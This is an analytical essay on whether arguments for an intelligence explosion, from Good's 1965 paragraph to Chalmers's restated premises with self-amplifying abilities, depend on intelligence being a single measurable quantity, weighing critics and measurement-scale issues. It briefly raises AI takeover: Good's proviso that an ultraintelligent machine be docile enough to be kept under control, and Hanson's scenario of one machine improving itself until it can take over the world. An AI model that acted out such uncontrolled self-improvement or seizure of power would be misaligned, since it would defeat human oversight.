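# Does the argument for an intelligence explosion need intelligence to be one quantity?

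## The argument, and four ways an AI system can improve

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the ability of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, caused by AI systems designing better AI systems, generation after generation. The idea goes back to about 1960, and for decades mainly philosophers, futurists and science-fiction writers discussed it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that some version of this process already operates, citing AI companies' reports that their own systems speed up their research.

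Nobody has settled whether that loop feeds itself strongly enough to run away. Critics argue that intelligence is not one quantity, so there is nothing that could explode. If they are right, the question is moot. Whether they are right depends on how the argument uses the word "intelligence", and the original version relies on it less than one might expect.

### Good's argument

The argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. In this early version, he describes machines only as better or worse and doesn't mention a quantity of intelligence.

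The version usually cited came six years later. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later quotations often drop that condition.

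Taken literally, Good's argument establishes only one round of improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that his text only implies that the better machine will design a better one still, and so on. The paper's definition of recursive self-improvement, the usual name for this loop, includes cases where progress merely speeds up by some multiple and cases where the gains fizzle out. Good gave no reason to exclude these. He did defend the first step beyond human level. In 1962 the computing pioneer B. V. Bowden said on television that building a machine with the intelligence of a man would be pointless, since human brains are easier to make by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, they could probably make it ultraintelligent for double the cost. That is a guess about one doubling of the budget, and it doesn't show that later generations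 would keep improving.

Good's definition also involves no score, since a machine qualifies by beating every person at every intellectual activity. When he described how to build one, he discussed its abilities separately. He expected computers to have pulse rates perhaps a million times faster than the brain's. But the brain works in parallel to a degree no computer then approached, and he thought the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too. He considered recall hard but storage easy, since a person cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime and a machine of the 1960s could already hold that many. In the partnership of a chess player with a computer, he credited the machine with speed and accuracy and the human with imagination.

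### Chalmers's premises and the proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises. He distinguishes three grades of system. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI before long (within centuries), that AI+ will follow soon after AI (within decades), and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, lack of inclination or deliberate prevention stops capable systems from using their capacities.

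He supports the first premise by noting that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and that the brain looks like a machine that engineers could one day emulate. For the second, he argues that the methods likely to yield AI, such as machine learning, can be extended. Good's loop first appears in the third premise.

Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀. Let δ (delta) be the amount by which AI₁ exceeds AI₀ in intelligence. Each later system AIₙ creates AIₙ₊₁, which exceeds it by at least δ. If every system can produce the next one, the chain eventually reaches superintelligence, or AI++, provided that enough steps of δ add up to it. To ensure that they do, Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. The number of generations required is then the logarithm of 100 to the base δ.

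What keeps the chain going is an assumption that Chalmers names the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls it the most crucial assumption in the argument, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, so that δ = 1.1. Ability after n generations is 1.1ⁿ times the starting level, and it passes 100 when n exceeds ln 100 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.3, which means at generation 49. (If each generation doubled the ability of the last, seven would do.) Now take the case Chalmers gives for diminishing returns, in which a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on by halves. The total is

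1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21,

a gain of about 21% however long the process runs. Most of it arrives in the first four generations. With steady 10% gains, two generations get about as far.

Gains can also shrink more slowly than by halves and still be too small to matter in practice. If the nth generation brings a gain of 10% divided by n, ability has no ceiling, but a hundredfold rise takes some 6 × 10¹⁹ generations. All three sequences start with the same 10% gain, so an observer who had seen only the first generation could not tell them apart. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a November 2026 roadmap for self-improving AI, warns that even demonstrated gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration.

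The thesis does not have to hold forever. Chalmers allows his reader to restrict it to one type of system, one value of δ, and a limited number of generations (he mentions 100). He also grants that the gains must eventually diminish because of physical limits. An opponent therefore has to argue that they diminish early, within the first 49 generations in the 10% case.

He offers little positive evidence. His example is Turing, whose design capacity, he says, was only relatively slightly greater than an average human's, yet this made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad gives two replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). The first is that the example is a single case from the dawn of computing, when easy discoveries were most plentiful. The second is that it conflates intelligence with design capacity, since many of Turing's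 contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and yet much less able to design a computer. Both replies seem right. They leave the proportionality thesis unsupported but don't refute it, and they suggest that the question calls for data on how design ability responds to gains of particular kinds, rather than armchair examples.

The thesis also doesn't determine how long the improvements take. Forty-nine generations would take 98 years at two years each, but less than a year at a week each. The generation time, from one system to its improved successor, is a separate quantity. Chalmers gets his "soon after" by also assuming that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

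### Four kinds of improvement

Chalmers stipulates that a system does not become more intelligent just by running faster. Many other writers would say that it does, as would most people in everyday speech. "More intelligent" covers at least four different changes to an AI system, and a loop of self-improvement could operate through any of them.

The simplest way an AI system can improve is in speed, doing the same thinking in less time. The second is information throughput, the amount of data or experimental evidence the system receives and can use per unit of time. The third is the number of copies of the system working in parallel. The fourth is quality, how good the thinking is when speed, information throughput and the number of copies stay fixed.

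The distinction between speed and quality is an old one. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called a human-equivalent mind with a faster clock "weak superhumanity", and reserved "strong superhumanity" for minds that think better. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would produce any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's experience. He clearly expected the answer to be no. This is an intuition rather than a result, but it does show that speed and quality are different notions.

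Speed also differs from the number of copies, because some work is a series of steps that each depend on the one before, and extra workers cannot start the later steps early. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical model of human work with AI, treats the search for new insights in AI research as serial work of this kind. In that model, more copies of a system do not help find insights, while a system that thought 100 times faster than a human researcher could do a year of that search in a few days. It is debatable whether the search is that serial, but if even part of it is, a loop that adds copies will behave differently from one that raises speed.

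The best-known division of this kind, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, has three forms rather than the four listed above. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent", as Pablo and Leo put it in their encyclopedia entry *Quality superintelligence*.

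Bostrom's speed and quality forms of superintelligence correspond closely to two of the four kinds of improvement. Parallel copies correspond to only part of his collective form, because a collective can also improve by being better organised. (His earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, because they are not intellects.) Information throughput has no corresponding form in his scheme. It is listed separately here because a system can be fast and clever, and run as many copies, and still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

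*Superintelligence 5*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, illustrates the differences with a baker, who may improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. Information throughput would be something like how often the baker gets to taste one. More importantly, the guide notes that it is not obvious how to multiply quality by a factor. Ten times the speed and ten times the copies are clear enough, and one can count data and experiments, but ten times the quality has no agreed meaning. This is partly because quality, as defined here, is whatever remains after the other three, which may itself be several things.

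Bostrom's forms suit different tasks, but he held that each could in time bring about the others, so that in the long run they can achieve the same things. It would then hardly matter which form a loop begins with. But if some kinds of improvement do not lead to others, a loop may improve one kind quickly and the rest much less. Tadepalli reaches a related result by treating more copies and more capable models as separate kinds of progress, and finds that the slower one determines the overall rate.

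### Three meanings of "one dimension"

In *Can intelligence explode?* (2012), the physicist and AI theorist Marcus Hutter asked what it could mean for intelligence to explode, a question he thought Chalmers had left aside. The question is difficult partly because "intelligence is one dimension" can mean three things, and the argument depends on them at different points. Later sections test each one.

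Saying that intelligence is one quantity can mean, first, that any two systems can be ranked, so that either one is more intelligent than the other or they are equal. Chalmers's AI+ presupposes such a ranking at least between machines and the most intelligent human. If one system writes better programs and another proves harder theorems, neither ranks above the other unless something fixes how much programming counts relative to proving. Good's definition avoids this problem because a machine that beats everyone at everything ranks higher on any weighting. But the definition sets a very high bar, since a machine fails to meet it if people still beat it at a single activity.

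A stronger meaning is that a number can meaningfully express the size of a gain. The definition of AI++ requires this, because "as far beyond" a human as a human is beyond a mouse compares the sizes of two gaps. The 10% gains in the arithmetic above require it too. A ranking alone doesn't show how large the gaps between systems are. If a system starts at 10 on some measure and gains 10% in each of 49 generations, it ends a little above 1,000. On the base-10 logarithm of that measure, the same history runs from 1 to just over 3. The systems and their order are unchanged, but on this scale the gain per generation falls from about 4% to about 1.4%, and the proportionality thesis fails.

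Chalmers saw this and asked for a measure that agrees well enough with intuition. But intuitions about how much more intelligent one system is than another are unsteady. Thorstad notes that the number of transistors on the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, so anyone who thinks intelligence is proportional to hardware must say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Most people wouldn't say that, but they couldn't give the right figure either.

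The remaining meaning is that different abilities rise together. If Good's reasoning works, it yields an explosion in the ability to design machines. The conclusion that human intelligence falls behind in general also requires other abilities to improve along with design ability. In the short essay *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) uses "intelligence" for a "panoply of cognitive capacities" that includes creativity, social intuition and wisdom, and then describes a loop that improves them all. Psychologists find that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but Chalmers concedes that this pattern need not hold among machines.

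Intelligence could be one quantity in one of these senses but not in another. We could measure programming ability on an excellent scale and find that it doesn't predict wisdom. If every ability rose in each generation, each system would rank above its ancestors, even if no one could say by how much, and systems from two rival lines of descent might still not be comparable. So a critic who shows that intelligence is not one-dimensional in one of these senses has not yet shown that it fails in the sense a given step of the argument requires. Chalmers thought the argument could do without intelligence altogether, and restated it in terms of specific abilities.

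## The objection that intelligence is not one quantity

Critics have argued for more than a decade that intelligence is not one quantity, but they disagree about what follows. Some conclude that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, so the phrase could never describe a machine. Others conclude only that intelligence can't grow explosively. The premise gives little support to the first conclusion and rather more to the second.

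### A ladder of minds

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that the word "intelligence" does not name a single quantity. His essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), published on his website The Technium, criticizes the way people picture intelligence as something like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end and a genius at the loud end. That picture makes it easy to imagine a level beyond the genius. But if it were right, Kelly argues, we should be able to rank a parrot, an octopus, a horse and a gorilla, and he knows of no evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in most other ways. Kelly expects machines to have a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses.

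The philosopher Vincent Müller put the complaint in mathematical terms in the 2020 version of *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He wrote that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seem to assume a total order of intelligent agents. In a total order, one of any two items always ranks above the other, and if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Strictly, this rules out ties, but nobody needs to rule them out, since two different minds could be equally intelligent. The alternative is a partial order, in which some pairs have a ranking and others have none.

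*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, makes the fullest case against ranking all systems in a single order of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are enormously many goals and environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to list them all and decide how much each one counts. If someone builds a model that does this anyway, and it gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, they say there will always be another model that is about as plausible and gives a very different number.

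People who raise this objection think it applies even to the broadest categories of ability. Psychologists distinguish accumulated knowledge and skill from flexible reasoning about new problems, and there is no obvious way to convert an amount of one into an amount of the other. *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, an essay in the newsletter AI Prospects, makes a similar distinction when it says that we call children intelligent for what they can learn but adults for what they can do. An adult with severe amnesia may keep great expertise and yet learn nothing new.

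Hutter and the AI researcher Shane Legg proposed a formula for an overall score, which adds up an agent's performance on all possible problems and gives more weight to the simpler ones. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly, calls this a good formal approach but suggests counting only the problems that matter for influencing the world. That change seems to me to remove the worst of the arbitrariness, because the weights now come from a purpose. But the resulting score no longer measures intelligence in general, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel said nobody could measure.

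Minds can still be compared even if intelligence is not one quantity. Strength also comes in different kinds, and nobody has a formula for weighing arms against legs. But as the blogger Scott Alexander remarks in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, we can say that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother and that Einstein is smarter than a toddler. These comparisons are easy because one side is ahead in almost every respect, so it hardly matters how the different abilities are weighted.

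### Better at every task

Take three imaginary systems, each with a score out of 100 on four tasks.

| System | Programming | Proving theorems | Diagnosing illness | Negotiating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 95 | 90 | 30 | 25 |

A beats B at all four tasks, so A's average is higher than B's whatever weights one chooses. A also stays ahead of B if one stretches or squashes the scores for any task, as long as higher scores stay higher. C's rank, however, depends on the weights. With equal weights, the averages are 70 for A, 60 for C and 55 for B. If programming and proving count for 40% each and the other two tasks for 10% each, C comes first with 79.5, against 73 for A and 58 for B. If those weights are swapped, C comes last with 40.5, against 67 for A and 52 for B.

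Let B's scores be those of the best human at each task. If A's lead is large enough, A meets Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote alongside Good's, requires performance far above the human level in "virtually all domains of interest". Both definitions rest on task-by-task comparisons, so neither requires an overall score. Kelly is therefore wrong that "smarter than humans" has no meaning, at least in the sense that Good and Bostrom gave it. His own essay lists kinds of mind that would be superior to ours in some way, including one that can create a greater mind, which can create a greater one still. This is the loop Good described, and it is hard to see what "greater" could mean there if Kelly were right.

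"Nearly every task" is a little less secure than "every task", because it depends partly on how the tasks are listed. A machine that loses to people only at diagnosis wins three of the four tasks in the table. If we divide diagnosis into 27 medical specialties, the same machine wins only three of 30. Bostrom's "domains of interest" doesn't specify the list. Good's version covers every activity, so the grouping doesn't affect it.

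Whether anyone could build such a machine is a factual question. Kelly predicts that no single machine will outdo people at everything they do, because engineers always face trade-offs and so a general-purpose mind can't match specialised ones. But a mind that loses to specialists could still beat people at everything. In the table, the specialist C beats A at programming and proving, yet A still beats B at everything. Trade-offs would keep people ahead at something only if human brains were already close to the limit of what a mind can do.

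*There are no free lunches* argues that they are not. Human brains have to save energy, shed heat and fit through a birth canal, and evolution shaped them largely for getting along in groups. A machine built for thinking could do without all of that. Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict more cautiously that people will probably stay ahead at some things as long as AI systems have a different architecture from ours. They count five-finger grasping and responding to emotional cues as tasks that require intelligence, and with a list that broad they may well be right. Good's definition would then never apply to any machine, though it would still make sense.

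Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would threaten human survival, agree that intelligence isn't a single quantity. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that animal intelligence isn't a single number either, yet humans far outstrip chimpanzees. They argue that a similar gap could open between AI systems and humans.

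This is a good answer to Kelly, and it doesn't require the more intelligent species to be better at everything. Squirrels remember acorns better than we do, but they are no threat to us. The example is weaker as evidence for an explosion. Humans did not surpass chimpanzees by designing better brains for their children, so it shows that a large gap can exist but not that a loop of self-improvement would produce one. It is also a single favourable case. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University whom Yudkowsky and Soares cite as a critic, had asked in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) what would happen if a supercomputer compared to us as an elephant does to a mouse. Elephants have much bigger brains than mice, but this hasn't given them power over the world.

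### What would be growing

In his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Davis objected to treating intelligence as a quantity, mainly when modeling its growth. Bostrom uses differential equations to describe how fast intelligence rises at each moment. Davis expected him to call this a simplification, but thought the argument depended heavily on it. Without a single variable, Davis wrote, Bostrom has much less reason to expect that AI will pass quickly from human to superhuman intelligence. Davis granted that processing speed and memory size are real quantities, but said we don't know how they relate to the quality of thinking.

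The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) that the argument does not need a single dimension of intelligence. MIRI noted that Bostrom offers his equations only as illustrations and that he says a mind's abilities could instead be represented as a surface in a space of many dimensions. Bostrom was also sceptical of single scores. He wrote that if we learned that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, since it might be a bundle of tricks for solving test questions.

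MIRI added an analogy in which a Sumerian merchant 5,000 years ago, soon after the invention of writing, predicts that writing will make "society's knowledge level" rise faster and faster. No single quantity of that kind exists, and history has since seen several different explosions of knowledge, but the merchant would still have had a better idea of the future than his neighbours did.

I find the analogy less helpful to MIRI than it looks.

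The merchant got the direction right, but he couldn't have said whether the change would take fifty years or five thousand, and Davis was asking about its speed.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel state the logical point behind Davis's complaint. A graph of an intelligence explosion has time on one axis and intelligence on the other. Without a linear ordering for the intelligence axis, they write, "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially". This is correct as a point about the word "intelligence", and they could have made it stronger, because exponential growth needs a scale on which doubling means something as well as an order. But they also ask for more than a growth curve needs, since it requires an ordering only of one line of systems, each the successor of the last, and not of all minds.

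Suppose an AI system has 100 abilities, each with its own sensible scale, and every system builds a successor twice as good at all of them. Any weighted average of the 100 scores then doubles with each generation. Model X and Model Y may give the same system different intelligence scores, but if both use weighted averages, they give the same growth rate. So having many dimensions doesn't by itself prevent an explosion.

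When abilities grow at different rates, whether intelligence has exploded can depend on the formula used to combine them, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect. Suppose a system scores 10 on each of four abilities, and one of them doubles in each of ten generations while the other three stay the same. The growing ability reaches 10,240, which is certainly an explosion in that ability. The ordinary average rises from 10 to 2,567.5, or about 257 times. The geometric average (multiply the four scores and take the fourth root) rises less than sixfold. The lowest score, a reasonable measure if one serious weakness ruins overall performance, doesn't rise at all.

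As with Chalmers's gains of 10%, whether growth looks explosive can depend on the choice of scale. When Kelly asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil answered that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so levels arrive at a steady pace. Kelly took this to be almost the opposite of an explosion, but a steady rise in levels and an exponential rise in complexity would be the same progress measured on two scales. Choosing between the scales requires knowing what an extra level allows a system to do.

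The economist Robin Hanson doubts that many abilities would rise quickly together. In "The Betterness Explosion", a 2011 blog post reprinted in the collection *Our Future*, he imagines someone who discovers a theory of betterness, uses it to become healthier, richer, better organised and better at improving the theory, and soon rules the world. The story is silly because "better" covers countless unrelated things, and Hanson thinks "intelligent" is nearly as broad. Making something smarter in general means improving a wide range of its abilities, which is usually slow. He allows for exceptions where something has been holding all of them back, as when a drug that dulled a person's whole mind wears off and many abilities return. In a 2010 post he compared minds to cities, which work well because people have got many details right.

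A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that comparing intelligence to betterness was unfair. The commenter argued that no mechanism could improve cups of tea, cars and girlfriends alike, but that one can easily imagine a mechanism that supports many kinds of intelligent behaviour. Hanson answered that theories of betterness can exist but "are unlikely to add great power". Another commenter thought an AI system wouldn't need a theory, since it could try changes to its own design and keep the ones that worked.

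The commenters are right that Hanson's parody doesn't prove anything impossible, but he didn't say it did. He asked for clearer signs that a general theory exists before anyone takes the fear seriously. Alexander's example of strength shows what such signs might look like: health, testosterone and training affect all of a person's muscles, so strong arms tend to go with strong legs. Finding out whether AI systems have common causes of this kind would take measurement. Hanson was also attacking only one version of the intelligence explosion, in which one machine improves itself within days or weeks until it can take over the world. He distinguished this from a world that gets faster at making itself more capable.

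Another objection is that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in two senses. When he argues, as Good did, that a superintelligent machine would design AI better than people do, the word means a broad collection of abilities. He then claims that the machine's rate of improvement would rise with its level of intelligence, which requires the word to mean a single quantity. Neither meaning seems to work for the whole argument. A collection of abilities has no single level to put into an equation, and each ability may need a different kind of improvement. A single quantity such as an IQ score would fit into the equation, but a machine could have a very high IQ and be useless at building AI.

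The charge is fair to the wording, but it leaves out a third possibility, that the quantity that grows is one member of the collection, the ability to design AI systems. If more of that ability leads to still more of it, it can grow explosively even if no one has a measure of intelligence. Chalmers makes this version of the argument when he restates it in terms of specific abilities.

This route also lets the loop start without an ultraintelligent system. If designing AI takes only programming and proving, System C is a better designer than A and the best humans, even though it can't be ranked against those humans overall and would never count as ultraintelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report a related warning from the philosopher Susan Schneider that people who expect AI to become just like us before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard.

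## The argument restated with specific abilities

Chalmers first assumes, for simplicity, that some measure gives every system an intelligence score. In the third section of his article, "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence", he drops this assumption and uses cognitive capacities instead, meaning specific abilities on which we can compare systems.

The new argument uses two specific abilities. G keeps the loop going, and H is an ability people care about. The original argument used intelligence for both, so a doubt about intelligence in either role counted against the whole argument.

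G has to be a self-amplifying capacity, an ability whose increase brings a proportionate or greater increase in the ability to build systems that have it. Chalmers suggests programming, since people could write a system that programs better than they do, and that system could write one that programs better still. H might be some particular kind of reasoning. His other candidates include doing science or philosophy, creating weapons, taking over the world, bringing about world peace and being happy. Most of these are not self-amplifying. A skilled peacemaker, for example, has no special talent for building better peacemakers, so peacemaking ability would increase explosively only if increases in a self-amplifying ability also increased it.

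He also defines G′ (G prime) as the ability to build systems that have G, measured in the same units as G. If G is a score on a programming test, a system's G′ is the highest score that anything it could build would get. Someone who scores 100 and could build systems that score up to 110 has a G of 100 and a G′ of 110. A high G doesn't guarantee a high G′, since an excellent programmer may have no idea how to write a program that programs.

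### Strict and loose tracking

The argument depends on how closely one ability follows another, and Chalmers defines a demanding and an undemanding version of this. G strictly tracks H if, for any two systems a and b,

whenever G(a) > G(b), then H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

If a has twice as much G as b, it must have at least twice as much H.

G loosely tracks H if a high enough G guarantees any given level of H. More precisely, for every level y of H there is a level x of G such that every system with G above x has H above y. Chalmers adds that this must hold "nonvacuously". If no system could have G above x, the condition would be trivially true.

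Under loose tracking, H can fall far behind G. Suppose that G starts at 10 and gains 10% per generation, and that H is its base-10 logarithm. H reaches 2 in generation 25 and 10 only in generation 218, by which time G has grown more than a billionfold. H gains only about 0.04 every generation, so it will eventually pass any level but will never speed up. Chalmers informally summarizes the argument as "G will explode, and H will explode with it", but loose tracking guarantees only that H will reach a high level, not that it will do so at an explosive pace.

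### The premises and the proof

The restated argument has two premises:

1. G is self-amplifying, starting from us.
2. G loosely tracks H in the systems downstream from us.

A system is downstream from us if it is at the end of a chain that starts with people and in which each system has more G than its maker. The conclusion is that, absent defeaters, there will be systems whose G and H both far exceed human levels.

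The first premise has two parts. First, people must be able to build a system with a higher G than their own, so that our G′ is greater than our G. Second, G must strictly track G′ in the systems downstream, which means that the ratio G′/G never shrinks as G rises. This ratio is the multiple of its own G that a system can achieve in what it builds.

The proof then takes a few lines. Call people AI₀, and call the first system they build that beats them AI₁. Let δ be G(AI₁)/G(AI₀), which is greater than 1. AI₁ has δ times as much G as people have, so by strict tracking it has at least δ times as much G′:

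G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(AI₀).

People built AI₁, so their G′ is at least as high as its G. Therefore

G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G(AI₁),

which means that AI₁ can build an AI₂ with at least δ times its own G. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and to every system after it, so after n generations G has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. With the scores above, AI₁ scores 110 and can build a system that scores at least 121, which can build one that scores at least 133.1. H follows from the second premise. Choose any level of H, and loose tracking supplies a level of G that guarantees it, which the chain eventually passes.

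The proof is valid, and a weaker first premise would be enough. The multiple could shrink for a while, as long as it stayed above some fixed number greater than 1. But the proof is short because the first premise already contains most of the conclusion. That premise is the proportionality thesis with "intelligence" replaced by a named ability. The restatement is still an improvement, because whether the thesis is true of programming, for example, is a much clearer question than whether it is true of intelligence.

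*The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers's 2012 response to 26 commentaries, reports a parody that shows how little the form of the argument proves. A teacher in an audience at Berkeley had pointed out that Good's reasoning seems to apply to teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher, who surpasses every existing teacher, could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers answers that it is far from clear that we could train a superteacher at all. It also doesn't follow that a teacher who is 10% better than another will have pupils who are 10% better, and the limits of the human brain may bring diminishing returns. The first premise assumes both that we can train a superteacher and that such gains carry over to pupils, and both assumptions look doubtful for teaching. A defender of the intelligence explosion has to show, on grounds other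 than the argument's logic, that AI design is different.

In the same reply, Chalmers answers the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, who feared that AI would leave out understanding. He says that one can equate intelligence with understanding and the argument will still go through, because systems with more understanding will be able to create systems with more understanding still. That may be true, but the substitution is too quick, since each new candidate for G needs its own evidence. Someone can understand grief or music deeply without being any better at building a machine that understands them.

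Thorstad accepts that the argument may not need the concept of general intelligence. He directs his criticism at the growth assumptions instead, which remain in the restated argument. He also checks whether Chalmers's example of Turing would work if design capacity replaced intelligence, and finds that it wouldn't. The example would have to show that a small lead in design capacity produced machines with a large lead in it. But it isn't obvious that Turing's machines had any design capacity at all, and what he designed suggests that his own lead over an average person was enormous. The restated argument is therefore clearer than the original but has, if anything, less evidence for it.

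Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the success of his arguments might depend largely on it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott came close, objecting that if each increase in intelligence is exponentially smaller than the last, the series reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because each system must exceed its maker by at least δ. That is correct, but McDermott's doubt then applies to the claim that such a system will always exist, as Chalmers acknowledged.

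### How far the premises can be weakened

Chalmers lists several ways to make the premises easier to satisfy, and two of them carry over from the original argument. The premises need to hold only for a limited number of generations, and only within one type of system, such as a family of architectures. Even if programming and reasoning are unrelated across all possible machines, the loop can run within one type if the two abilities rise together there and systems of that type can build better ones of the same type. Finding a system that programs brilliantly but can't reason therefore refutes very little. But AI systems might at some point design successors on quite different principles, and someone would then have to establish the premises again, because the earlier evidence would cover only the old type.

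If H tracks G only loosely, a given rise in H can take more generations. Chalmers imagines that a hundredfold rise in H might require a thousandfold rise in G. If G rises 10% per generation, that takes 73 generations, compared with 49 for a hundredfold rise in G.

He also allows for two abilities that can drive the loop only together. G and H are jointly self-amplifying if high values of both lead to significantly higher values of each. This is probably closer to how AI research works than a single G would be.

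The remaining change is that the systems that are good at G need not be good at H themselves, provided that they can build systems that are. Chalmers calls the ability to build such systems H′. He doesn't find it especially plausible that better designers will be happier, but finds it somewhat more plausible that they will be better at creating happy systems. Happiness could then rise in what he calls "a line of offshoots", systems that the designers build but that take no part in building the next designer. A line of systems good only at programming could produce doctors, diplomats and weapons in the same way.

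### What the first premise still takes for granted

Like the original argument, the restated one needs a scale on which proportions are meaningful. Chalmers's formal definition of a measure requires only that a system with more of the capacity gets a higher number. He adds in brackets that one might also require degrees of the number to correspond to degrees of the capacity, and the argument depends on this stronger requirement.

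Suppose each system can build a successor that makes half as many mistakes as it does. The share of tasks done correctly goes from 90% to 95%, then 97.5%, then 98.75%, and can never rise more than about a ninth above its starting value. The average number of tasks per mistake doubles every time, from 10 to 20, 40 and 80. Both measures put the systems in the same order, but the ability is self-amplifying only on the second. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes a similar comparison and concludes that a measure such as the mean time between failures could go to infinity without anything very strange happening. The system would just have reached 100% reliability on that kind of task.

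Whether to count tasks per mistake or the percentage correct depends on the purpose. Someone marking an exam has good reason to use the percentage. Someone who needs a thousand steps in a row to go right has good reason to count tasks per mistake, because a system that is 95% reliable per step will almost certainly fail, while one that is 99.9% reliable has about a 37% chance of success.

The choice also affects how people report progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that chess ratings are a logarithm of playing strength, so researchers who report that chess AI improves only linearly could just as well report that it improves exponentially.

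Researchers have begun to look for scales of AI ability on which ratios make sense. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies a rule from measurement theory, which classifies scales by which changes to the numbers leave their structure intact. On a ratio scale, such as length in metres, you can change the unit but not the zero. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that AI should have ratio scales, with a zero that means no demand on an ability. In this respect its scales resemble kelvin rather than Celsius, whose zero is arbitrary. But its scoring guides only sort tasks into ordered levels from 0 to 5. Even with a true zero, somebody would have to show that something else doubles between level 2 and level 4 before we could call level 4 twice as demanding.

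*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) shows what such evidence could look like. It gives language models sequences to continue and rates each sequence's difficulty by its description length under a reference model. If the resulting abilities are on a ratio scale, changing the reference model should multiply every model's ability by the same factor, as converting kelvin to rankine does. It should not also add a constant, as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does. The paper treats its comparison of twelve models as just an empirical check. A high correlation between abilities measured with different reference models would not be enough to pass it, because Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same temperatures also correlate perfectly.

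H is less demanding than G in this respect. Loose tracking concerns whether H reaches given levels, so stretching or compressing the scale for H makes no difference as long as the scale still has no top. In practice, we need only an order and a threshold set in advance, such as designing a vaccine without human help.

This also protects the argument against misleading choices of scale. An enthusiast can make almost any steady improvement look explosive by measuring G on a scale that stretches towards the top, such as tasks per mistake. But stretching G doesn't change H. If the improvement in G was really petering out, H will stay below the mark, and the second premise will fail instead of the first. Relabelling can't make both premises true, provided that H was fixed beforehand.

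Another difficulty is that Chalmers defines G′ as a property of the system alone, although what a system can build also depends on the computers, data and time available to it. With a thousand times the computing power, the same AI system could presumably build a better successor. His conclusion applies only in the absence of defeaters, which include disasters and resource shortages. But he concedes in a footnote that the line between circumstances that stop a system from using a capacity and circumstances in which it never had the capacity is blurry, and that resource limitations could fall on either side. If a shortage of chips is a defeater, the first premise can be true even though no explosion happens, but if the shortage limits the capacity itself, the premise is false. The world is the same in both cases, so a claim that programming is self-amplifying isn't very informative unless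 it also specifies the resources.

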